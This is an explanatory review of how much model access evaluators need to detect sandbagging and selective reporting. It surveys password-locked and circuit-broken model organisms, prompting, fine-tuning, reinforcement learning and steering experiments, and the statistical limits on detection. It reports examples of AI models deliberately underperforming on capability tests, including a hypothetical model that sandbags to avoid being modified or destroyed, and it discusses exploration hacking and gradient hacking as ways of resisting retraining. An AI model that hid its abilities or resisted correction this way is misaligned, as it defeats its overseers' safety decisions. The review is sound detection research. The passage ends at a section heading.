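# What depth of model access evaluators need to catch sandbagging and selective reporting

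## Sandbagging, selective reporting and the kinds of access an evaluator can have

An AI evaluation consists of a set of questions or tasks, a way of running an AI model on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Companies use evaluations to advertise their models and to decide whether a model is safe to release. Even a well-designed evaluation can mislead if the model performs below its real ability, which is called sandbagging, or if the developer publishes only the results that suit it, which is called selective reporting. An outsider's chance of catching either depends on how much access the developer gives, which can range from typing questions into an interface to retraining the model and reading the company's internal logs.

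### Models, and how a test score feeds a release decision

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of a large network influences the next. Training sets these weights. The network works through an enormous amount of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The list of these directions, one per weight, is called the gradient. When someone types in a question, the network turns it into numbers and passes them through layer after layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each question, while the weights stay the same. At the end, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software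 picks one.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to make a raw model follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. An evaluator can also use it, for instance by training the model on a few worked solutions to see whether its score jumps.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by guiding a novice through work with a pathogen or by breaking into computer networks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) notes that companies widely use such evaluations to trigger conditional safety plans. Suppose a company's plan requires extra filters and tighter control over users for any model that scores above 50% on a virology test. A model that scores 30% is released without them. If it could have scored 55%, the company has released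 it with less protection than its own policy requires. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, such a model may lack appropriate safeguards, adequate monitoring after release, and restrictions on access.

A developer can have reason to push its model's score down on a danger test and up on the public benchmarks that companies use to compare their models with rivals'.

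### Sandbagging

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. "Strategic" means that the developer or the model underperforms because it expects to benefit. The post illustrates this with an imaginary company, WordMill.

In one example, a company called WordMill finds in private tests that its model is far better than humans at changing people's political opinions. WordMill knows which persuasion test the regulator will run, so it fine-tunes the model to do badly on that test, passes, and releases the model. The post compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker fitted diesel cars with devices that lowered emissions only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

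In another example, the model adopts the strategy on its own. It has acquired goals that its developers never intended, and it deliberately makes mistakes on a test of whether it can copy itself off the company's servers, because a good score might lead the company to modify or destroy it. The post also describes a hypothetical model with a less sinister goal. WordMill has trained this model to value profit, and its training documents mention that evaluations cost €100,000 and that models must stay below certain thresholds. The model recognises that it is being tested and keeps its score down to save the company money.

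A model may also score low because the evaluator used poor prompts, allowed too little time or left out tools the model needed. Training can also lower a score by accident. The post describes a model whose training data happened to include weaker models' wrong answers to the same exam, so it tends to repeat their mistakes. Nobody planned the low score, and the post does not count it as sandbagging. Readers of a published score often can't rule out an unplanned low score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. Many reports gave some basic information on how testers had tried to draw out performance, but readers might need more detail to judge whether a result came close to the model's true capability.

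The evaluator sees the same 30% in all of these cases. According to the post, it may be hard to show what a developer or a model believed while underperforming, and some cases are borderline. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer might try to remove a dangerous skill but only hide it, producing a sandbagging model by mistake. They define sandbagging by concealment, without requiring a strategy, and concealment (by the model or its developer) is the easier criterion to apply.

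Sandbagging concerns tests of what a model *can* do. A model can also mislead evaluators on tests of what it *would* do, by behaving better than it would in ordinary use, but the post treats this overperformance as a separate problem.

### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means publishing some results, variants or outcomes and withholding others, so that the published picture misleads. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI testing, warns that small changes in prompts or formatting can shift a score significantly, which leaves room for cherry-picking. Suppose a model averages 50% on a benchmark, and its score varies with the prompt format by a standard deviation of 3 points. A company that tries twenty formats and publishes the best score can expect to report between 55% and 56%. Because that score is a real result, an evaluator could detect the problem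 only by seeing the other nineteen runs.

Omission can also make a model look safer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point to developers who report only the danger tests run with safeguards on, which makes the model appear less dangerous than it would be once users got around them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, borrows the term "file drawer" for unpublished results and calls for developers to disclose any legal or strategic constraints on publication.

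A developer can instead publish a true score from a different model. Companies keep many versions of a model, from snapshots taken during training to variants tuned for particular customers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Substitution can also happen without intent to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded providers sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model without telling the evaluator. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to specify which version they tested.

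The remaining form is contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* recounts that the model regularly solved the easy problems only if they had gone online before 5 September 2021, about when its training data ended. *The Benchmark Trap* notes that training on examples chosen to resemble the test has an effect similar to memorisation. Contamination is often accidental, because companies train on web data and test questions circulate there. It becomes selective reporting when the developer publishes the score but doesn't disclose the overlap, or never looks for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether they checked.

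### The levels of access

Much of the vocabulary for describing model access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper borrows "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software security testing, where they describe how much of a system's internals the tester can see. It adds "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

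Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access because there are far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and the findings depend on that guess. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access to the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that break the model, examine its internal representations, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant skills. With outside-the-box access to the developer's records, the auditor can learn what shortcuts the developer took and what its own tests found. Casper and colleagues concluded that audits should always disclose what access the auditor had, and that high-stakes audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access.

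The main objection is security, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues answered that auditors could run their procedures through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors. They admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. They also based their argument on what each kind of access makes possible, and did not compare how much auditors with different access caught on the same task.

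Fine-tuning is hard to place in this scheme. Casper and colleagues placed it under white-box access, but two papers from January 2026 moved it in different directions. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access and reserve white-box access for evaluators who can also change the training objective. Brundage and colleagues, in their summary of access levels, list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, along with training data and source code. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, so the differences don't reflect a dispute between rival groups. A company can sell fine-tuning through an interface without revealing the model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, so it makes more sense to treat fine-tuning as a separate level of access.

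| Access | What the evaluator gets | An example of what it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs, with or without the model's written reasoning | Put 500 exam questions to the model and count the right answers |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus limited internal information, such as token probabilities | Notice that the model gave the right answer a 45% probability while printing a wrong one |
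| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen data, perhaps without seeing the weights | Train on a few correct solutions, then run the exam again |
| Weight (white-box) | The weights, and so the activations and gradients | Build a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to flag patterns that go with deception |
| Records (outside-the-box) | Training data, evaluation logs, unreleased variants, internal results | Compare the published score with every run in the company's log |

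The first four rows are roughly ordered by depth of access to the model, but access to records is separate. An evaluator with all the released model's weights could not learn from them that the company ran the exam twenty times. The complete log would show the repeated runs, but the evaluator might still have no way to test whether the model held back in all of them. Drug regulators and reviewers face a similar choice of records, from a journal article to a trial's full internal report to the data on each patient. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside AI evaluators still had only black-box access in January 2026.

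Evaluators can also be given a version of the model without refusals or filters, a form of access that does not fit on the ladder. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and many add separate programs, called classifiers, that block suspect inputs and outputs. A model that declines every question on a virology test scores zero, however much virology it knows. Some developers therefore give evaluators a "helpful-only" variant, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch the classifiers off. Charnock and colleagues classify this as black-box access because the evaluator may still only send questions and read answers, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. The variant removes one innocent reason for a low score, but a model can still answer willingly and get the answers wrong. The evaluator also has to trust that the variant matches the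 released model in everything but its refusals.

### The elicitation gap, and why closing it is not detection

Elicitation is any attempt to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or training. The elicitation gap is the best performance that current methods can elicit minus the performance observed in the evaluation. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* defines a model's actual capability as the best it can achieve with the best elicitation techniques currently available, and suggests approximating this in practice by what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model in a set period.

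Take the model that scored 30% on the virology test. An evaluator fine-tunes it on some correct solutions, tests it again, and gets 55%. The elicitation gap is 25 points. It would be a mistake to read all 25 as concealment, because fine-tuning can teach as well as reveal. So the evaluator gives the same training to a comparable model that is known to be honest, and that model gains 10 points:

(55 − 30) − 10 = 15

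Only 15 of the 25 points are suspicious, and even those aren't proof, since the first model may have been less used to the test's format. Chance could also explain them. If the honest model also started at 30%, and the four scores are independent samples from a 100-question test, the standard error on the 15 points is about 9.5 points, so the result is weak evidence. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

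Whether this matters depends on the decision at hand. A company that wants to know how dangerous its model is can stop at elicitation. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, the relevant score is 55%, which is over the 50% threshold, regardless of why the model originally scored 30%. Detection means deciding whether the model is sandbagging, which requires clearing honest models as well as catching dishonest ones. An evaluator who accused every model that improved under training would catch many sandbaggers but also wrongly accuse many honest models. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of their sandbagging models, but sometimes raised the scores of honest ones too.

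They could tell the two apart afterwards because they had built the models themselves. With an ordinary commercial model, nobody outside the company knows whether it is sandbagging, and perhaps nobody inside does, so researchers can't check whether a detection method is right. They therefore use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to show a fault so that they can test methods for finding it. For sandbagging, they usually use password-locked models, which perform well only when the input contains a particular cue, such as a string of characters. Performing well with the cue proves that the model has the hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues required each of their sandbagging models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task, and the password could not hint at how to solve the task.

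This certainty has a drawback, which is that password-locked models may not behave like models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. A password-locked model hides its skill because someone trained it to, and it need not reason about doing so. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may also be easier to unlock by training. A model that reasons its way to underperforming might be easier to catch if its reasoning is visible, or harder if it adapts to resist elicitation.

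## What theory says each kind of access can reveal

### Answers alone

Suppose a strong model gives each possible answer to every test question with the same probability as a weaker, honest model. An evaluator with black-box access then cannot tell the two models apart. A rule that flags the strong model 60% of the time also flags the weak one 60% of the time, because the rule depends only on the answers, and their probabilities are the same for both models.

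Few imitations would be that exact. Statisticians measure the imperfection with the statistical distance *d*, the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers. If the honest model picks option A on a two-option question 30% of the time, and the sandbagger picks it 30.01% of the time, *d* is 0.0001. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives how the distance grows over *n* independent queries. Imagine generating the two models' answers in pairs, arranged so that they match as often as possible. They differ on any one query with probability *d*, so they match on all *n* with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Whenever they all match, the evaluator sees the same answers and reaches the same verdict. This limits how far the share of sandbaggers flagged (the true-positive rate) can exceed the share of honest models flagged (the false-positive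 rate):

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ ≤ *n* × *d*

With a distance of 0.0001 and 1,000 queries, the difference is at most 0.1, so an evaluator who accepts wrongly accusing 5% of honest models could catch at most 15% of sandbaggers. With 10,000 queries the limit on the difference rises to about 0.63, but an actual test may fall far short of it. In the two-option example, the sandbagger adds one A in 10,000 answers, while chance alone moves the count by about 46 either way.

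All this assumes that the sandbagging model is good at imitating a weaker one. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that language models generally do better on easy problems than hard ones, so a model that gets too many easy questions wrong can stand out. Suppose an honest weak model gets 95% of easy questions right and a clumsy sandbagger gets 60%. An evaluator who asks 20 easy questions and flags any model with fewer than 16 right will catch about 95% of such sandbaggers and wrongly flag about 0.3% of the honest models.

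Grey-box access helps against imitators between these extremes because the evaluator can read the 30.01% directly instead of estimating it from millions of samples. But the evaluator still has to know that an honest model would show 30%, and this check also can't catch a model that copies the weaker model's probabilities exactly.

### Behaviour that rarely appears

A hidden behaviour may also appear on only a small fraction *p* of inputs. The chance of missing it in *n* random queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 inputs, Srivastava calculates that 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 4,606 give a 99% chance. Drug regulators use the same arithmetic to estimate how common an unobserved side effect could be. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that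 if a side effect never appears among *n* trial patients, the upper 95% limit on its frequency is 3/*n*. A side effect that never appears in a trial of 300 people could therefore still affect 1 in 100.

Here *p* is the frequency among the *evaluator's* inputs, which may differ greatly from the frequency in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested on few snowy days and then sold to someone who always drives in snow. A password makes the mismatch extreme. If the password is eight random lowercase letters, an evaluator guessing at random would need over 600 billion queries for a 95% chance of hitting it. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava proves that if the triggers are scattered at random through the possible inputs, *n* queries find one with probability at most *n* × *p*, whatever the strategy.

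*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly avoids the 3/*p* rule. It takes the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolates to the much larger number of queries a released model will receive. The method assumes that queries after release resemble the test queries. This assumption fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

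### Why training on correct answers should expose a hidden skill

Suppose a model works out the right answer to a virology question, detects that it is being tested, and gives a wrong answer instead. Training it on correct answers penalises each wrong answer, which weakens the tendency to switch. The model can already answer the questions, so training only has to remove that tendency. Redwood Research argues that this should take few examples, as removing refusals does, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. If the evaluator trains the model on 50 worked answers and its score then jumps on 450 unrelated questions, that suggests it already had the knowledge, because 50 answers could hardly teach the content of the other 450.

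A second post, Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, states that training on demonstrations brings a model up to the level of the demonstrations or of the best imitation it is capable of, whichever is lower. A model that still plays worse than a chess grandmaster after training on the grandmaster's moves was probably never able to play at that level. If it matches the grandmaster, it may have been able to play even better, but the training can't show how much better.

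So the argument depends on good demonstrations, which are expensive for long tasks and don't exist for tasks that no human can do. Even a good human demonstration can be wrong for the model, because the model may work differently. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. A model forced to copy a human hacker step by step might fail at a break-in it could manage in its own way.

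Evaluators can also trust fine-tuning only if the model can't steer its own updates, which researchers call gradient hacking. For example, a model might arrange its reasoning so that any change to its goals makes its answers worse, and training then leaves the goals unchanged. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger judged this so difficult that evaluators could probably trust fine-tuning until models were well beyond human ability. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports that view with evidence from developers who deliberately try to make models resist retraining. One such method optimises the weights directly for resistance, but several hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning still undo it. A model that can influence only its own thoughts and outputs should find resistance harder than a developer with full control of the training.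 According to the post, though, resistance methods may improve, and a model might start interfering earlier in training than these methods do.

The last premise is that the training questions resemble the test and the test resembles the use that matters. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the sandbagging. Random splitting solves this with thousands of similar questions but not with ten very different tasks. A model might also notice that it didn't write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and go back to sandbagging when it continues its own text.

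The premise that demonstrations are available looks the most likely of the three to fail in the near term, because the abilities that worry evaluators most are often ones that nobody can demonstrate safely or cheaply.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some success to start from

An evaluator who can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one. For example, checking whether a program broke into a test server is easier than writing the program. Reinforcement learning uses such checks. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a grader marks each one right or wrong, and the training software reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so the software has nothing to reinforce.

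*I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the chance of such an empty group as (1 − *p*)ᴷ, where *p* is the success rate and *K* is the number of independent attempts. With a 10% success rate and 16 attempts, nearly one group in five is empty. With a 0.1% success rate and 64 attempts, only about 6% of groups include a success, though training could still start slowly. If a model held its success rate to one in a million, only about one in 16,000 groups of that size would be useful for training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that no amount of sampling helps when the success rate is exactly zero.

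More sophisticated algorithms don't remove the obstacle. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved that, for a simplified class of language models, such an algorithm can learn from few graded answers but still needs a minimum amount of computation. That minimum rises as good answers become rarer in the starting model.

A model is exploration hacking when it deliberately avoids successful attempts so that training can't reinforce them. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that found an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system in code it read during its original training. The evaluator rewards the model for breaking into a Linux machine, but it never tries the flaw, so it never gets the reward. Exploration hacking is harder for a model that doesn't know which actions will succeed, because it may take one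 by accident. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues showed that models trained to avoid success could resist reinforcement learning, but training on example solutions quickly recovered the skill.

From the outside, exploration hacking looks the same as real inability, since the score stays flat in both cases. Hubinger suggests training first on weak demonstrations, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. If graders also can't judge the results, Taylor and colleagues see little option beyond training against sandbagging on tasks that can be checked and hoping the effect carries over to those that can't.

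### What the weights add

An evaluator with the weights can look for signs of concealment inside the model, but how much this reveals depends on how reliable those signs are. Srivastava analyses a probe that reads activations and flags inputs on which the model has switched to its hidden behaviour. Suppose the probe catches 90% of such inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 26% of a sample, the estimated share of inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. With 1,000 samples from real use, the standard error is at most about 2 percentage points. If the probe instead catches 60% and wrongly flags 40%, the maximum rises to about 8 points. The correction works only if the evaluator knows the probe's error rates, and measuring them requires cases with a known answer, such as model organisms.

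Weight access cannot guarantee detection either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient method can find, even from the full weights.

Two of the same researchers, with other colleagues, later showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) that it is sometimes possible to remove such behaviour without finding it. They give the example of a program that does addition but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and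 taking the most common answer makes errors rare, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* itself wrong.

If a model's correct answers follow a linear formula, an evaluator with only black-box access can use the method to estimate the correct answer for a given input. The method queries the model at random inputs on a line through that input, extrapolates to it from the answers, and takes the median over repeated runs. A company that rigged a tax-fraud model to clear one favoured taxpayer would not change the estimate for that taxpayer, because the method does not rely on the model's answer about them.

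The conditions are restrictive. The model must be accurate on average, which the evaluator can check on random samples. The inputs must be spread uniformly over the possible range, and the true answers must closely follow a simple function, such as a straight-line formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can beat training a new model from scratch in every setting. If the right answers have no pattern, knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another.

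Questions for a language model are far from uniform, and their answers follow no simple formula. Sandbagging also violates the condition on average accuracy, because a sandbagging model is wrong across the whole test and right only in exceptional cases, such as when it sees a password. A method that replaces exceptional answers with the model's usual ones would remove the hidden skill. This might make the model safer, but the evaluator would not learn what the model had been able to do.

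### Why omissions need records

Suppose two companies have identical copies of a model. One runs three safety tests and publishes all three results. The other runs the same three and a fourth, which goes badly, and publishes only the first three. Both copies produce the same answers, activations and gradients, and respond the same way to fine-tuning, so no examination of the model, at any depth of access, can show which company withheld a result. Evaluators need access to the company's records to find the omission.

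An evaluator can detect an inflated score without any log by running the published test again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, argues that repeated queries are easy and give faithful evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Suppose a model averages 50% across ordinary prompt formats, but the published score of 55% is the best of twenty. An evaluator who tries several ordinary formats will get about 50% and can say that the published score is unrepresentative.

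The re-run may not catch the inflation if the evaluator uses the company's own format, because that format may suit the model better. A gap between the company's score and the evaluator's wouldn't establish selective reporting, because the same gap could appear if the company ran the test once and got lucky, or if the provider served the evaluator a different version of the model.

Re-running the three published tests also wouldn't reveal the missing fourth, since all three results may be correct and reproducible. The evaluator might think of the fourth test independently and run it, which would reveal the danger. That may be enough to decide about release, but it wouldn't show that the company already knew. If the missing result came from a variant that the company has since deleted, the evaluator can't run the test on that variant.

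Records can also expose sandbagging that the developer planned. A company that fine-tuned its model to fail a particular test had to assemble wrong answers to train it on, and those answers may still be in the training data. But an evaluator who receives a log from the developer has to either trust that it is complete or check it against records that are harder for the developer to edit, such as bills for computing time.

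## Experiments on recovering hidden skills: prompting against fine-tuning

### Models that underperform on request

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning exposes a hidden skill by hiding one and then trying to recover it. They first needed to know that a language model could do badly on some questions and not on others, which Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of their tests, in which the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) told a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. The model got such questions wrong, although it readily answered them correctly under control instructions.

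*Lessons from a Chimp* describes another experiment, in which researchers did not tell the model to fail but supplied a motive for failing. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

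An evaluator who controls the prompt can simply delete an instruction to underperform. For a harder test, researchers trained the behaviour into the weights.

### Greenblatt's password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. For four of their five tasks, they started from existing models with about seven billion weights. Deepseek models wrote programs (3,837 problems), solved mathematics problems (12,500) and explained what was wrong with faulty code (3,726). Mistral-7B answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark (15,439). In the fifth task, tiny networks applied simple functions to short lists of numbers.

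The main method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations for programming and mathematics, and the exam questions came with an answer key. On the three tasks that require long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. In programming and mathematics, the models came close to their scores with the password. Recovering performance on the exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

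Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. A letter from A to D carries at most two bits of information. A model can fit ten such answers by memorising ten letters, without changing how it approaches the questions. Memorising a page of working code means storing far more information, so the easiest way to fit it is to use the programming skill the model already has.

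The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B, but no matter how many examples they saw, they often stayed far below their scores with the password. In the task of explaining faulty code, the reference explanations were good, but the locked model had trouble imitating them and stayed well below its best performance. It came very close to its best after training on explanations from the strongest unlocked version of the same model. Both results fit Redwood Research's rule about the limits of demonstrations.

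Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety test Anthropic ran on Claude 3. Anthropic checked the model for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding skills that the earlier version lacked, this training might not have brought them all out.

Training a model on one subject usually recovered hidden skills in others too. A model trained on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics did as well on the other branches as a model trained on a mixture, even when each branch had its own password. Results on the exam questions varied more by subject. Such transfer could help an evaluator who can write demonstrations of ordinary chemistry but not of weapons chemistry. But the models were also underperforming on the subject used for training, so the result does not show that training on a subject where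 a model already performs at full ability would recover hidden skills in another.

Recovery also worked when the lock was not a literal password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that did well on mathematics problems in English and badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation, or the reverse. A few demonstrations unlocked these models just as easily.

### Where reinforcement learning failed

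Greenblatt and colleagues also considered an evaluator who can grade answers but has no good ones to train the model on. In one method, called expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on its 64 best answers. They did this for 50 rounds. In another method, the model wrote two answers to each problem and the researchers trained it to prefer the better one.

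Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code, provided that the weak model the locked model imitated sometimes succeeded. They did worse in mathematics because the weak model, Pythia-1B, almost never solved a problem, which left few correct answers to reinforce. They could not recover the skill of a model that had learned to print random tokens. Brief supervised fine-tuning on answers from Pythia-7B, a somewhat better model, often produced enough successes for reinforcement learning to reach a high score in fewer steps.

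These models were imitating an honest attempt by a weaker model, so some of their attempts succeeded by luck. Jang and colleagues worked with models that fail on purpose. They trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers, to put bugs in its code when the prompt contained signs of a safety evaluation. The model passed about 20% of test cases when those signs were present and about 65% when they were not. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a version lightly trained to add bugs but barely changed the score of a strongly trained one. Supervised fine-tuning on a smaller model's solutions, filtered for quality, returned both versions to their normal level within about 100 training steps. An evaluator may therefore not need a stronger model to write the demonstrations, as long as someone can check that they are correct.

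### When prompting is enough

Prompting needs only black-box access, so how much access evaluators need depends partly on how often prompting can replace fine-tuning. Evaluators commonly use two prompting techniques. In few-shot prompting, they put several correctly answered questions before the real one. In prefilling, they write the start of the model's reply, such as a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, and the model continues from there. Prefilling works only if the interface allows it.

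In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a harder kind, called circuit-broken, whose training also changes the model's activations when the password is missing. Prompting recovered multiple-choice skills from both kinds of model, while steering did not. In code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the skill of the circuit-broken models.

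Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested Hofstätter's two kinds of model and tested four larger models that they had only instructed to underperform. Those four scored between 17% and 47% on MMLU without elicitation. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly after the better of the two prompting techniques and after the better of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on a small sample (four demonstrations for the instructed models).

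| Model | How it hides the skill | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Instruction | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 51 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction | 28 | 74 |
| Mistral, base version | Password | 58 | 39 |
| Mistral, chat version | Password | 51 | 21 |
| Mistral, base version | Circuit-broken | 61 | 58 |
| Mistral, chat version | Circuit-broken | 28 | 34 |

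Neither method was better on every model. Prompting did much better on the plain password-locked models, which is less surprising given Greenblatt's finding that multiple-choice skills take hundreds of demonstrations to recover. Fine-tuning did much better on two of the instructed models. On Mistral-24B, adding five correct examples to the prompt even lowered the score, from 24% to 16%.

Fine-tuning on so few examples also gave inconsistent results. The 64% for Qwen3-32B is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 19 points, so an evaluator who trained the model once could easily have seen a score around 45% and underestimated the model's ability. An evaluator with fine-tuning access should therefore also try prompting, repeat the training several times, and keep the highest reliable result.

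Weight access made fine-tuning more consistent. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model was sandbagging. They then trained only adjustments to those heads. This brought both password-locked models to about 52%, with less than 2 points of variation between runs. That is far better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same small sample, but no better overall than prompting, which reached 58% and 51% without access to the weights.

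### Why steering failed, and a version that works

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, attribute the failure of steering to the way it changes the model's activations. They found that a password lock has a threshold. The locked and unlocked states have distinct values along one direction in the activations, and accuracy stays low until the value passes a point between them. Steering shifts the value by a fixed amount, which has no effect if the result falls short of that point. Le and colleagues instead set the value directly to the one they had measured when the model was answering honestly.

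The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did better than it had with the password. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

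However, Le and colleagues measured the honest value by giving the model its password, which a real evaluator would not have. When they built the reference without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Adding a few of the same model's honest answers to harmless science questions raised this to about 90%. The method can therefore recover much of the gap from a few honest answers, but it does not provide a way to get them from a model that never answers honestly.

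Hidden skills were harder to recover from circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built themselves, their steering method recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why a single edit to the activations fails on such models. In a plain lock, early layers encode the decision to sandbag and a later layer acts on it, so an edit between the two can reverse the decision. In a circuit-broken model, successive layers rewrite the activations, and the later layers undo the edit.

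An evaluator who relies on multiple-choice scores could conclude that a skill is back when the model still can't use it. On Hofstätter's circuit-broken model, the steering method of Le and colleagues seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% counting only coherent text.

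Fine-tuning circuit-broken models therefore recovered 19% or less of the gap in the work of Le and colleagues, but succeeded on Hofstätter's programming task. The researchers built their models differently and trained them on different examples, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The results do show that some trained-in concealment can survive a round of supervised fine-tuning.

### Training with a supervisor weaker than the model

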